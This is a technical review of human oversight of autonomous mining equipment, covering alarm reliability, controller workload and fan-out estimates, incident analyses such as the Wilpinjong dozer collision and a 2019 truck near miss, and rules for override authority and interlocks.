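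More recent work is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) found that people ignored sound cues for road hazards whether or not the cues were reliable. It also cites driving-simulator studies in which different false-alarm rates led to similar compliance. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that false alarms have often harmed performance and trust more than misses have, but that performance can fall without any loss of trust. Asking mine controllers whether they trust an alarm may therefore not reveal whether the alarm is slowing them down.

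### Why air traffic controllers did not cry wolf

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored real alerts or responded to them more slowly.

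The share of false alerts can't explain why these controllers did better than the students, since 56% of the alarms were real in the student experiment and 55% in the air traffic data. The two groups differed in how much they already knew. The controllers were watching the same aircraft the alerts were about, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The students had to stop one task and do mental arithmetic for another.

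In a mine, whether people miss or ignore an alarm probably depends on its type. A controller may see on the map that a grader is heading for a truck's path, so an alarm would confirm what they already suspect. But the map doesn't show that a lidar has begun to fail, so a sensor alarm is more like the students' gauge. The air traffic results support this distinction, because controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise.

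The air traffic study compared five facilities, according to its conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), so it could have missed a moderate effect.

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), another study of American air traffic control, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. The estimate relies partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't show whether they ignored real alerts.

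### How far the laboratory resembles a control room

In the student experiment, the gauge failed about once a minute for 40 minutes. In the invented mine, a dangerous fault occurs once in 120 hours, which is about 7,200 times less often. A green or red flash after each trial also showed students whether they had been right, whereas a mine controller may never find out why an alarm went off.

These differences suggest that the problem could be worse in a control room than in the laboratory, since no experiment described here tested a rate close to one real alarm in 159. Other differences suggest it could be less severe. A student who misses a gauge reading loses a small bonus, while a controller knows that someone could die. Controllers also have years of experience and colleagues who may call on the radio.

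The experiments are therefore good evidence that false alarms can slow people down, especially when they are busy and have to check another display, but they are not a reliable guide to how much slower a mine controller would be.

### Complacency when the alarm is silent

A person who trusts an alarm system too much may stop checking for the faults it misses, which researchers call automation complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that this occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Controllers typically work under these conditions.

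In the drone experiment, pilots without an alarm spent 13% of their time looking at the gauges, and those with a perfect alarm spent 6%. Spending less time on the gauges made sense because the alarm never failed, but the pilots would have been less likely to notice if it had missed something. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures spent 19% of their time on the gauges, yet they detected fewer failures in busy periods than pilots without an alarm.

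In the invented mine, the system misses one dangerous fault every 200 shifts. A controller cannot realistically keep checking 25 trucks for something that rare.

People in the pit can be complacent too. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction in front of an autonomous truck, which braked. The driver passed less than 10 m from the truck, did not stop and did not report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop. The truck might not have been able to stop on a wet road.

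### Evidence from mines

The most direct mining evidence comes from the underground loaders at Northparkes. Operators had to acknowledge every fault message, including the many that mattered only to engineers, and got used to doing so. At least once, an operator failed to react to a critical error, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say could have had serious consequences. Nobody has published how many messages there were before and after the number was cut, or whether responses improved, so the case shows that this failure happens but not how common it is.

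A field trial at the Morenci copper mine in Arizona did count the alarms. Ruff (2006), in *Evaluation of a radar-based proximity warning system for off-highway dump trucks*, fitted a radar warning system to a crewed truck and compared its rear alarms with video for seven days. The truck reversed 618 times and the system gave 580 alarms:

- 102 were false, set off by things like ruts and small rocks.
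- 243 came from objects the driver already knew about, such as the rock pile at the loading area.
- 235, or 41%, called for action or extra care.

The radar missed nothing, but researchers found the sound disabled at the end of the shift. Drivers had rejected an alarm that was useful 41% of the time, a far higher share than one in 159, so the share of real alarms is not the only thing that matters. This alarm sounded nearly every time the truck reversed, and it kept pulsing while the object stayed in range.

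The trial is 20 years old, but Burgess-Limerick also reported frequent nuisance alarms in mine vehicles, which suggests the problem was not limited to one product. In both cases, drivers can check an alarm by looking out of the window, whereas a controller in a distant city has to rely on another screen or call someone.

Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas visited an Australian underground mine in February 2024 for *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*. They interviewed ten people, including five control room operators, and watched the work for three days. The loader system had visual alarms but no sounds, so an operator looking at another screen could miss an alarm.

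The operators did not all describe the same alerts. Most knew about camera and sensor faults, but not all mentioned environmental conditions. They relied on the system to point out anything abnormal, but found it hard to see the road well enough to prevent the tyres from slipping. One operator said it was difficult to concentrate after long periods of monitoring. This small study covered one site and did not measure how many alarms people missed.

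A log of acknowledgements does not measure whether operators paid attention to a warning. At Northparkes, operators acknowledged messages they no longer paid attention to. At the Queensland gold mine, provisional results from video of ten operators showed that they often glanced at a warning without touching the screen to acknowledge it.

### Do fewer alarms help?

Of the common remedies, only cutting false alarms gives operators less reason to disbelieve an alarm. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated chemical plant with 92 participants, mostly engineering students. One group had the original alarms, and another had the same alarms with non-critical ones filtered out. The groups performed about equally well in two scenarios without an alarm flood, but the group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors in a third scenario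 that had one.

That group also kept the plant stable for longer in the flood. This appeared as longer "response times", because the measure in this scenario ran until the operator's last action before the temperature spiked. The time to the first action did not differ significantly. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

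Mines can use the method in the previous section to remove messages that need no action without detecting fewer faults. Raising a detector's threshold is harder to justify, because the detector then misses more real faults. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the invented mine's false alarms from 15 a shift to 1.5 but reduces detection from 95% to 80%. About one alarm in 20 would then be real. If the share of real alarms that controllers respond to in time rose from 60% to 90%, they would deal with 72% of dangerous faults instead of 57%. If it rose only to 70%, they would deal with 56%, slightly fewer than before.

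Another approach is to sound an alarm only for something the person hasn't noticed. *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* tested this in a virtual construction site and found that it could reduce unnecessary alarms. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* considers eye tracking for a similar purpose. This approach would have suited the Morenci drivers, who already knew about the rock pile. But people can look directly at a vehicle without registering it, so a glance should not be enough to silence an urgent alarm.

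### Likelihood displays

A likelihood display shows how probable it is that an alarm is real. For example, a system could label an alarm "probable" if a second sensor also indicates a fault, and "possible" if it does not. Suppose the second sensor confirms 95% of real faults and 5% of false alarms. In the invented mine, the controller would get less than one "probable" alarm a shift, and about one in nine of these would be real, compared with only one in 3,000 "possible" alarms.

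This would make the "probable" alarms much easier to believe. Controllers would learn to ignore the "possible" ones, which would still include 5% of the detected faults. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors err independently, but one patch of mud covering both could cause a false alarm that is labelled "probable".

At Morenci, Ruff and the manufacturer graded the warning by distance. The new version gave three quick pulses when it detected an object and sounded continuously only when the object was very close. They were still testing whether drivers would accept it. Grading by distance makes the warning less annoying, but drivers still can't tell from it whether the object is real.

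### Added sound

Adding a sound is a good remedy when people don't notice an alarm. The loader operators who have only visual alarms would probably benefit from a sound for the few faults that need a quick response.

But sound also interrupts whatever the person is doing. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found some evidence that it draws attention away from other tasks. They also found that compliance fell as false alerts increased, so adding sound to an unreliable alarm could interrupt people more while they respond to it less. At Northparkes, operators could listen to a microphone on the loader, but they left it off because it gave them more noise than useful information.

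Burgess-Limerick points out that how well an alarm engages conscious attention depends on its novelty. A sound that a controller hears 15 times a shift will soon stop engaging it, however loud the sound is. Seat vibration, which Burgess-Limerick recommends for distracted or tired drivers, would probably also lose its effect if it were frequent.

### Training

Training can help people understand alarms. It should be able to close gaps like the loader operators' uneven knowledge, provided it covers what the system cannot detect as well as what each alert means.

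Telling people which kind of error an alarm tends to make may not stop them from disbelieving it. Participants in both the student and drone experiments were told in advance whether to expect more false alarms or more misses, and the false alarms still slowed them down. Telling people the actual rate may help more. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) changed the false-alarm rate of a system that finds naval mines in sonar images and told only some participants the rate. The rate had a significant effect when people did not know it, which suggests that mining companies should at least tell controllers when a software update changes how often an alarm is false.

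In the invented mine, though, controllers who were briefed honestly would learn that 158 out of 159 alarms are false. Practice could change what they experience. If the mine added one realistic test alarm a shift, about one alarm in 15 would require a full response. The tests would have to look exactly like real alarms, and controllers would have to treat each one as real until they had checked the truck. Otherwise, the tests would give them another reason to assume that nothing was wrong.

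## How many machines can one person supervise?

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into an excavator with a person in the cab. The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 m sideways and hit it several more times because it had not yet reached its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, once its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

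The person supervising the dozer was working on a fault in another one. That person had only three dozers, while a controller may have about 25 trucks, so a safe limit must depend on more than the number of machines.

### How the Wilpinjong collision happened

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes a collision that happened while a trainee was controlling three dozers from a trailer, with an experienced operator supervising. The dozers were pushing waste rock along parallel strips, called slots, in a zone about 300 m long and 135 m wide. The excavator was working behind the slots, scraping loose rock off the pit wall and piling it into a windrow between itself and the dozers.

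The zone had two virtual fences. One raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the other stopped any dozer from leaving. Neither could prevent this collision, because the excavator was already working inside both.

The dozers' control system also had no way to detect the excavator. The mine had not fitted it with the dozers' positioning system. It carried a unit from the mine's dispatch system, but a damaged sensor had disabled the unit. The excavator's operator relied on the radio and on seeing the dozers.

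After a meal break, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer, but not where each dozer was working. The excavator operator thought all three dozers had moved to the southern end and began working south along the wall. One dozer had not moved, and piled rock hid it. The windrow ended at slot 16, and the excavator entered the slot as that dozer was reversing to start its next push.

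Another dozer, about 50 m away, had just stopped pushing. The trainee had switched to it and was trying to find out why.

### Why nobody saw it on the screen

The workstation showed four camera views from the selected dozer and, in a small side panel, two from each of the others. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the display contained the information but did not present it in a way that helped the operator stay aware of all three machines. They call the operator's failure to notice "entirely understandable", because people are very poor at watching for rare events.

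The layout suited fault-finding because the dozer with the fault filled the main screen. But the dozer about to hit something had no fault, so nothing drew anyone's attention to the side panel. The trainer's presence did not help either. A camera overlooking the whole area might have helped, but staff had not reset the area cameras, and their picture shared a screen with the dispatch system.

The mine had one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, three in 2017 and four in 2018. Its risk assessment did not consider whether more dozers, moving more often, needed extra controls. The assessment listed collision avoidance for crewed machines, but the mine rejected this as not reasonably practicable.

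After the collision, the mine installed a system that automatically stops any dozer that comes within 20 m of the excavator. Anyone working in the zone now carries a device that can stop every dozer within 400 m, and the area camera has its own screen. The automatic stop is probably the most important of these changes, because it works even when the operator is looking elsewhere. If the trainee had taken ten seconds to notice the first impact, select the dozer and stop it, the dozer would have stopped pushing only four seconds sooner.

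### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can handle. A simple estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it before leaving it again.

N = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a truck runs for 18 minutes between requests, and each request takes the controller 45 seconds. These figures are invented to match a common staffing level.

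N = 1,080 / 45 + 1 = 25

While one truck works through its 18 minutes, the controller has time to deal with 24 others. The extra 1 is the truck itself.

The controller in this example is busy every second of the shift. If one truck develops a fault that takes ten minutes to sort out, about 13 of the other 24 will need attention in that time. Because the controller has no spare time to catch up, each of the 24 eventually waits nine or ten minutes, and the mine loses nearly four truck-hours. With 15 trucks, seven or eight would need attention during the fault, and the mine would lose about one and a half truck-hours.

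Even without a long fault, the estimate holds only if requests arrive at perfectly regular intervals. If they arrived at random, there would be a 63% chance that another truck would need attention before the controller finished with the current one.

The formula also leaves out much of the job. A controller who turns to a truck has to work out where it is and what it was doing, which adds to the 45 seconds. Radio calls and reports leave less time for every truck. The table, again with invented figures, shows how quickly the number of trucks one person can supervise falls when this time is counted.

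| Assumption | Trucks per controller |
| --- | --- |
| The original estimate | 25 |
| Each request takes 15 seconds longer | 19 |
| Radio calls and reports take 20 minutes of every hour | 16 |
| Both of these | 12 |
| Both, with 15 minutes of every hour kept free for faults | 7 |

A mine could replace these figures with times from its own logs. The result would still be an upper limit, because the formula assumes that a machine signals when it needs help.

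The Wilpinjong dozer did not signal for help. It could make up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect, so its neglect time was long in production terms. With an excavator working beside its slot, however, an operator could safely ignore it for less than one pass. Neglect time therefore depends on what is near the machine as well as on its reliability, and the number of machines one person can safely supervise can fall mid-shift when a crewed vehicle arrives.

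### How many machines people supervise in practice

The figure of 25 trucks comes from a controller interviewed for Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), which compared the causes of incidents at a mine with its workers' experiences. The figure describes how a company staffed its control room and doesn't show that 25 is safe. The same controller called the work "relentless" and pointed out that at a crewed mine, 40 drivers could think for themselves.

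*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the controller's job. Over six years, Chirgwin observed seven control rooms, some for crewed fleets and some for autonomous ones, at four Australian coal and iron ore companies. Chirgwin also spoke informally to more than 100 people in the industry and worked as a controller for five months.

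Controllers at mine sites often went up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went the whole 12-hour shift without one. Several fell asleep at their desks. Even when a colleague or supervisor covered for them, they generally came back early.

Chirgwin also listed 232 tasks involved in running a mining fleet. On average across the seven control rooms, controllers were responsible for 52 of them, and no other role was responsible for more than 17. Some of the work seemed unnecessary. Every controller interviewed had to write manual reports on what happened during the shift, although the fleet system already recorded a great deal of data.

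Chirgwin did not measure workload directly or relate it to the number of trucks, and having done the job may have shaped what Chirgwin noticed. The missed breaks are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of how hard the work was.

At the Northparkes mine, one person could control four loaders, but the underground crews found this too tiring and settled on three as the best number, according to a 2017 case study that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues summarise. Some crews gave each operator three loaders, while others let the three operators on shift share all the loaders.

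A loader needs more attention than a truck because the operator fills each bucket by tele-remote control. If filling took one minute and the rest of the trip took three (invented times), the fan-out estimate would be four loaders, which would keep the operator busy all the time. With three loaders, the operator would be free a quarter of the time. The crews' choice fits this pattern, although they judged by fatigue rather than by formula.

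How many machines a person can supervise also depends on experience. When another Australian coal mine introduced semi-autonomous dozers, operators began by supervising two and gradually worked up to four. The Wilpinjong trainee was supervising three, but the NSW Resources Regulator does not list that number among the causes of the incident.

### Newer findings

More recent work supports the view that supervision is demanding but doesn't give a better number. In February 2026, Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* summarised a doctoral thesis by Erik Lund. The thesis combined a review of earlier research, interviews with technology developers, and a case study of an autonomous transport system in a Swedish mine. Lund found that operators had less manual work but more responsibility for monitoring the system and stepping in when something went wrong.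 Developers also tended to overlook the operators' role when designing new systems.

*Visual working memory training enhances simulated mine monitoring performance*, a report on a laboratory experiment, repeats the claim that watching many screens raises controllers' mental workload. It cites Chirgwin as one of its two sources, so it does not independently confirm the claim. Better evidence would come from a trial that gave the same controllers different numbers of trucks and counted what they missed.

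### What distance removes

A driver feels a rough road through the seat. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that people supervising loaders from a control room may not know how bad the road is, and may let the machines travel at speeds that cause extra repairs. Operators find other cues to replace some of this lost information. One at Northparkes judged when the bucket had reached the ground by the shake in the camera picture, which nobody had designed as a signal.

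Remote controls may not need to recreate everything a driver feels. In trials of tele-remote dozers that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe, picture quality affected performance most, and adding motion made no further difference. A better camera may therefore be more useful than a moving seat, at least for pushing rock.

Informal conversation is harder to replace. At the underground mine that Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues visited in 2024, control room operators felt isolated because the crew underground worked a different shift. They spoke mainly to supervisors, dispatchers and technicians, and some had lost interest in their weekly pre-shift meeting. Lund's thesis also warns that automation can make the work less social.

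A controller who rarely talks to people in the pit is less likely to hear about things that no system records, such as a soft road edge or a colleague's plan to move a grader.

Moving to a city has had mixed results for controllers. In Chirgwin's study, those in city centres seemed to get better breaks. But many now drove for more than half an hour after a 12-hour shift, most crews still seemed understaffed, and controllers at one company appeared to have lost some of their authority to make decisions.

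### When nobody has the whole picture

At Wilpinjong, control room staff knew where the dozers were, and the excavator operator knew where the excavator was. Their conversation after the meal break was the best chance to combine the two, but they talked about what the excavator would do next, which probably felt like enough. The mine later created a point on the access ramp where operators must talk to the control room whenever they enter or leave.

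The same arrangement worked in May 2018, when an autonomous drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were operating another drill. Someone had updated the autonomous drill's boundary incorrectly. Workers nearby saw it cross and called the control room, and the controller stopped it about 15 m from the crewed drill. Nobody was hurt, according to the summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce. The controller's software contained the wrong boundary, so the controller probably would not have noticed the mistake from the screen alone.

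This rescue depended on the machine moving slowly and the call getting through. After the first impact at Wilpinjong, the excavator operator could not reach the control room because others were using the radio channel. By the time the operator had changed channels and got through, the dozer had stopped by itself.

Supervising more machines usually means talking to more people. Controllers get requests by radio, by telephone and from people in the room. Someone calling from the pit can't tell whether the controller is busy, so they may repeat the request or assume that the controller is ignoring it. Routine requests to enter the site also interrupt builders while they edit the map, which takes sustained concentration. Another person could take those requests, leaving the controller's channel free for calls about moving machines.

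### Taking over from the machine

A person who takes over has to understand the situation before doing anything useful. A good handover from the previous shift makes this easier, because the controller already knows which truck has been losing its radio link and which road is wet.

Automation can give people more time for handover, but the extra time helps only if the mine sets it aside. At Northparkes, the loaders kept working through the shift change, so the crews were under less pressure to hurry. But at the mine that Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues studied, handovers were short and varied from one operator to another.

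Fatigue makes a takeover slower and less reliable. *Reframing Fatigue in Mining*, a review of more than 350 sources, defines fatigue as physical, mental or emotional impairment that reduces safe and effective work. Early studies in the review mostly concerned heat and physical effort, while newer ones increasingly cover shift work, lost sleep and mental workload. A controller who has sat in a cool room for ten hours without a break can therefore be badly fatigued. Any estimate of how many trucks one person can supervise also needs to account for breaks, since someone else has to supervise the trucks during them.

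Lynas and Horberry (2011), in *Human Factor Issues with Automated Mining Equipment*, reviewed experience from other industries and warned that passive operators may lose both situation awareness and skill, leaving them unable to correct a malfunction. One of their examples, which resembles Wilpinjong, is the crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401 in the Florida Everglades in the early 1970s. The crew were dealing with a faulty indicator light when the autopilot disengaged by accident, and their conversation drowned out the alarm.

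How much skill matters depends on what the mine expects the person to do. Truck controllers don't normally drive the trucks, so they need to be good at diagnosing faults and directing traffic, while the field crew needs to stay good at driving. Dozer operators get regular practice because they make the first push of each mission by tele-remote. Loader operators get practice with every bucket, but they will lose much of it if automatic bucket filling becomes common. They would then fill only the buckets that the machine could not, which are likely to be the hardest.

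Some longwall coal mines rotate people between the surface control room and underground work, which keeps their skills fresh and limits their time at screens. Rotation would be difficult if the control room were hundreds of kilometres from the mine, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues expect further automation to leave fewer underground jobs to rotate through.

### Does automation lighten the work?

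Automation clearly reduces the burden on drivers. They no longer spend a shift in a vibrating cab, and the mine needs far fewer of them. The evidence is less favourable for control room staff. Several of Chirgwin's controllers who had worked with both crewed and autonomous fleets had expected automation to make their lives easier, but found it gave them more to do, more to think about and more people to talk to.

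The loader operators in the 2024 study disagreed about mental workload. One said it was about the same in the control room as in manual operation, and another said it was higher. A third pointed out that conditions underground had added pressure. Some of these operators ran one loader and others ran up to three, which may explain part of the disagreement.

These accounts are compatible because automation can reduce the total work at a mine and still increase the load on each person who remains. The small decisions and problems that 25 drivers used to handle now go to one controller. The load is also uneven, with quiet monitoring for an hour and then several faults at once, so an average over the shift would hide both the boredom and the overload.

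The heavy workload that Chirgwin describes has other causes besides automation. Some control rooms were short of people, some ran crewed and autonomous fleets together, and managers kept adding tasks. Companies can change all of this without changing the trucks. In the invented example, radio calls and reports take 20 minutes of every hour. Suppose half of that time goes on reports the fleet system could produce itself. Removing them would raise the estimate from 16 trucks per controller to 20. If the mine kept the controller at 16, the controller would have ten more minutes an hour for faults and breaks.

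## Who may override the machine or its safeguards?

An override is a human command that replaces the machine's decision, and most overrides are routine. For example, a truck may stop because it has detected something on the road. A field worker drives out, finds a tumbleweed and radios the controller, who orders the truck to carry on.

Ordering a stopped truck to carry on is riskier than stopping one, because the order overrides the truck's reason for stopping and relies on what one person saw a minute earlier.

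### Commands that reduce risk and commands that can add it

Stopping a truck or a zone, or slowing the fleet, usually reduces risk. Risk can increase when someone restarts a truck, declares an obstacle clear, takes over the controls, changes a boundary, or bypasses an interlock (a device that blocks an action until some condition is met).

*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes several ways a restart can go wrong, which the researchers discussed with nine people from the industry at a workshop in May 2021. They considered a generalised mine, so the findings may not apply to every system. After an override, a truck travels some distance before its obstacle detection works fully again, and the person who approved the restart may not know how much clearance the truck needs. If several trucks have stopped, the controller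 may release the wrong one. One field worker can approve the override even when several people are in the area, so someone else may walk in just as the worker gives the all-clear.

Taking over a machine without realising it can be dangerous. In June 2014, an autonomous truck drove up a windrow while someone was calibrating it from the cab. According to the regulator's summary, reproduced by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, that person had apparently switched the truck to manual mode by accident 15 seconds earlier. A wrong boundary can go unnoticed for longer, as with the drill that crossed into a crewed area in 2018.

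A command's name is a poor guide to its risk. In 2019, a "Deactivate vehicle" command set two trucks moving, although its name suggests it would make things safer. A better test is whether the command allows anything to move that could not move before.

### Why anyone may stop a machine

A person needs to know of only one problem to justify stopping a truck, but restarting it requires knowing that the path is clear, that nobody is beside the truck and that the fault has gone. Few people in an autonomous mine can see all of that from where they are. A needless stop can be reversed in minutes, but a mistaken restart can cause a collision, which cannot be undone.

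Suppose four people are near a hazard, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing it. The chance that someone stops the truck is 94% if any of them can stop it, but 50% if only one of them can.

The same people should have to agree to a restart. If one person's all-clear is enough, a hazard has a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Having two people check separately lowers the chance to 25%, but it stays at 50% if the second person trusts the first person's check.

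Giving everyone a stop button could cause needless stops, but the lost time may be small. Suppose 50 people each stop the whole fleet for no good reason once in 200 shifts. The mine would have a needless stop every four shifts. If each stop held 25 trucks for ten minutes, the mine would lose about 4 of the 1,200 truck-hours in those four shifts, or 0.35%. Buttons that stop only nearby trucks would reduce the loss further.

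Hard braking is a more serious objection. At Jimblebar, Pascoe and colleagues linked 38 incidents involving driverless trucks to lost communications, which made the trucks stop at once and often leave their lanes. A deliberate emergency stop could make a truck slide out of its lane on a wet ramp. People should therefore also have a gentler command for when nobody is in immediate danger, such as slowing the fleet or stopping each truck at the end of its section. If a truck is heading for someone, whoever sees it should still use the emergency stop and accept the risk of a slide to avoid a likely collision.

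Production pressure affects both commands to stop the fleet and commands to restart it. People may expect criticism for a needless stop and thanks for getting the fleet moving again. Participants in the haulage workshop named pressure on the controller as one cause of a wrong override. Mines can make stopping easier by reviewing needless stops without punishing anyone for them.

Strict restart rules also put pressure on the workers who carry them out. If a fleet had 15 false detections a shift and each check took ten minutes, a field worker would spend two and a half hours a shift on checks. People with that workload may start giving the all-clear from a distance. The remedy is to reduce false detections, because relaxing the check would remove protection when a detection is real.

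### How two stopped trucks drove off

The near miss of 29 December 2019 shows how a harmless-looking override can remove a safeguard. DMIRS describes this sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the autonomous fleet failed.
2. Some crewed vehicles lost their links. Two autonomous trucks nearby stopped in exception mode, held by the safety bubble around those vehicles.
3. Staff thought the trucks had lost their links too, and sent two operators to recover them manually.
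4. Believing that no autonomous truck in the area could resume, someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles there.
5. As the operators were about to board the trucks, staff deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its link. The safety bubble disappeared.
6. The trucks returned to autonomous mode, sounded their horns twice and drove forward to carry out their last command.
7. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

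According to the regulator's earlier, shorter summary, the first truck was moving as the operator entered the cab, so the horn may have given the operator very little warning.

The main mistake was thinking that the two trucks had stopped because they had lost communication, when both still had working links. The shorter official summary, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce, also says that the trucks had lost communication.

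That belief made deactivation seem harmless, because removing other vehicles from the system would make no difference if the trucks could not resume. But the safety bubble around those vehicles was holding the trucks in place.

The operators also treated stationary trucks as safe to board. They did not recognise that the trucks were in exception mode and could restart by themselves.

Several barriers were missing or did not work:

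- **Suspension.** Nobody suspended the trucks before the operators approached. This alone would probably have prevented the near miss, even if everyone had remained wrong about the network.
- **Mode lights.** The operators did not look at them.
- **A check on deactivation.** The software allowed staff to deactivate a vehicle that was holding trucks. DMIRS lists people's ability to override critical safety controls as a contributory cause.
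- **Detection of people.** The trucks did not detect anyone about to board.
- **A backup network.** The communications network had limited redundancy, so the loss of one trailer was enough to start the sequence.

DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. Mines should also assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control, and consider moving stopped trucks by tele-remote or "follow me" operation.

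Clearer procedures would help, but an interlock on deactivation would be stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the situation. The software could list the trucks that a deactivation would release and block the command until someone had suspended them.

### The tip light and the unlocked area

Two problems at Jimblebar show what can go wrong with simpler commands. A light at the crusher tells drivers whether there is room to tip. When a driverless truck's assignment failed, a controller had to check the light and then make the truck tip by remote command. Trucks still sometimes tipped on a red light after automation, according to an account that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote.

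This seems to have been rare. Pascoe and colleagues linked the changing crusher lights to one incident with driverless trucks and four with crewed trucks. Even so, the controller should not have to remember to check the light. The mine could connect the light to the tip command so that the command does not work when the light is red.

Driverless trucks also drove into closed parts of the mine because a command was missing. When people closed an area for work, someone in a light vehicle had to lock it in the software to keep the trucks out, but some people forgot or didn't press the button properly. Pascoe and colleagues counted six incidents in which virtual zones were missing or wrongly applied.

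Rules about authority cannot solve this, because the workers were already allowed to lock the area. They needed a reminder before leaving the vehicle and a clear signal that the lock was on. Participants in the haulage workshop also noted that a worker might not add a lock because someone else has already locked the area, and might then lose protection when that person leaves. They added that workers on foot cannot see where the locked area ends, and suggested marking its edge with a laser, augmented-reality glasses or a beeper.

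### Who should have which authority

The Department of Mines and Petroleum tells mines to set authority levels, restrict certain functions to authorised people, and control who may change the system and when. Its 2015 code does not assign each power to a role. This table shows one possible assignment, based on the incidents and the workshop.

| Role | May do alone | May do with evidence or a second person | May not do |
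| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone in the autonomous area | Stop nearby trucks with a remote stop | Nothing further | Restart a truck |
| Field crew | Stop trucks and lock an area | Declare a path clear after inspecting it. Board a truck after confirming that it is suspended and shut down | Release someone else's lock |
| Controller | Stop or suspend trucks, stop a zone, slow the fleet | Restart a truck after a field check. Deactivate a vehicle after suspending every truck it is holding | Bypass a protective function |
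| Supervisor | Stop or suspend trucks, stop a zone, slow the fleet | Give the second approval for a restart after a fault, a slide or a fleet-wide stop. Approve a temporary bypass with a maintainer | Approve their own request |
| Builder | Close a road to autonomous trucks | Open a road or enlarge a boundary after someone checks it on the ground | Release an unchecked change |
| Maintainer | Bypass a function on an isolated truck in the workshop | Bypass a function elsewhere with a supervisor's approval and an expiry time | Return a truck to autonomous work with a bypass still active |

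A remote emergency stop is useful only if the person carries it and it works where they are standing. Participants at the haulage workshop warned about people leaving their vehicles without one and about radio shadows where it has no effect. They suggested a boom gate that opens only if the visitor has an active device. The mine would still need to test coverage behind pit walls and large machines.

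Before restarting a truck remotely, the controller should give the truck's number and have the field worker read back the number on the truck. The field worker should check the place where the object was and the whole distance the truck will cover before its detection works fully. The controller should send the restart command only after everyone in the area is accounted for and the field worker has confirmed being clear of the truck.

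Requiring two people to approve an override adds protection only if the second person has separate information. A supervisor looking at the same screen as the controller may make the same mistake. For a restart after a slide, one person could check the road while the other checks the truck's fault record and the positions of nearby vehicles. Requiring two approvals every time a truck stops for a tumbleweed would probably turn the second approval into a formality.

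Some systems require a special code to resume after a fleet-wide stop, according to Hassall and colleagues. The code confirms that someone is allowed to restart the fleet, but not that the roads are clear.

A bypass should expire automatically, for example at the end of the shift, so that nobody has to remember to remove it. If the protective function is still faulty then, the truck should stop normally and stay suspended. Locks and suspensions, however, should stay in place until a person releases them, because someone may still be standing beside the truck when a timer runs out.

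For each restart or bypass, the mine should log who requested it, who approved it, which machine it affected, what evidence they used and when it ended. The Department of Mines and Petroleum already expects mines to record changes to the control system and check periodically for unauthorised changes.

### Why an analysis of failed parts misses these events

In a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), engineers work out how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. For the communications trailer, they might write "coverage lost, trucks stop, production delayed", which would be correct but would make the failure look safe.

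The danger in 2019 came from the order of actions during the recovery. If staff had suspended the trucks, then deactivated the vehicles and then boarded, the trucks would not have moved. The trucks, the safety bubble and the horns all worked as designed, and little apart from the trailer failed.

The FMECA at the haulage workshop included human tasks. Participants listed pausing or restarting the wrong truck as possible errors. They expected a wrong restart to mostly cause lost production, because the truck would usually fail safe. That assumption is weakest in the first few metres after an override, when the same participants said detection might not work fully.

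### What System-Theoretic Process Analysis adds

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with commands rather than parts. Analysts define the accidents they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each machine and what information comes back. They ask how each command could be unsafe if it is omitted, wrong, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for the wrong duration. Finally, they look for the causes of unsafe commands, including mistaken beliefs, and write rules to prevent them.

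The haulage workshop applied this to pausing or suspending a truck before someone approaches it. The table summarises its answers.

| How the command could go wrong | The workshop's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | Someone presses the button but nothing happens |
| Given incorrectly | Someone selects the wrong truck, or releases it instead of pausing it |
| Too early | The truck stops too close to other vehicles or a junction |
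| Too late | The truck hits another machine or a windrow |
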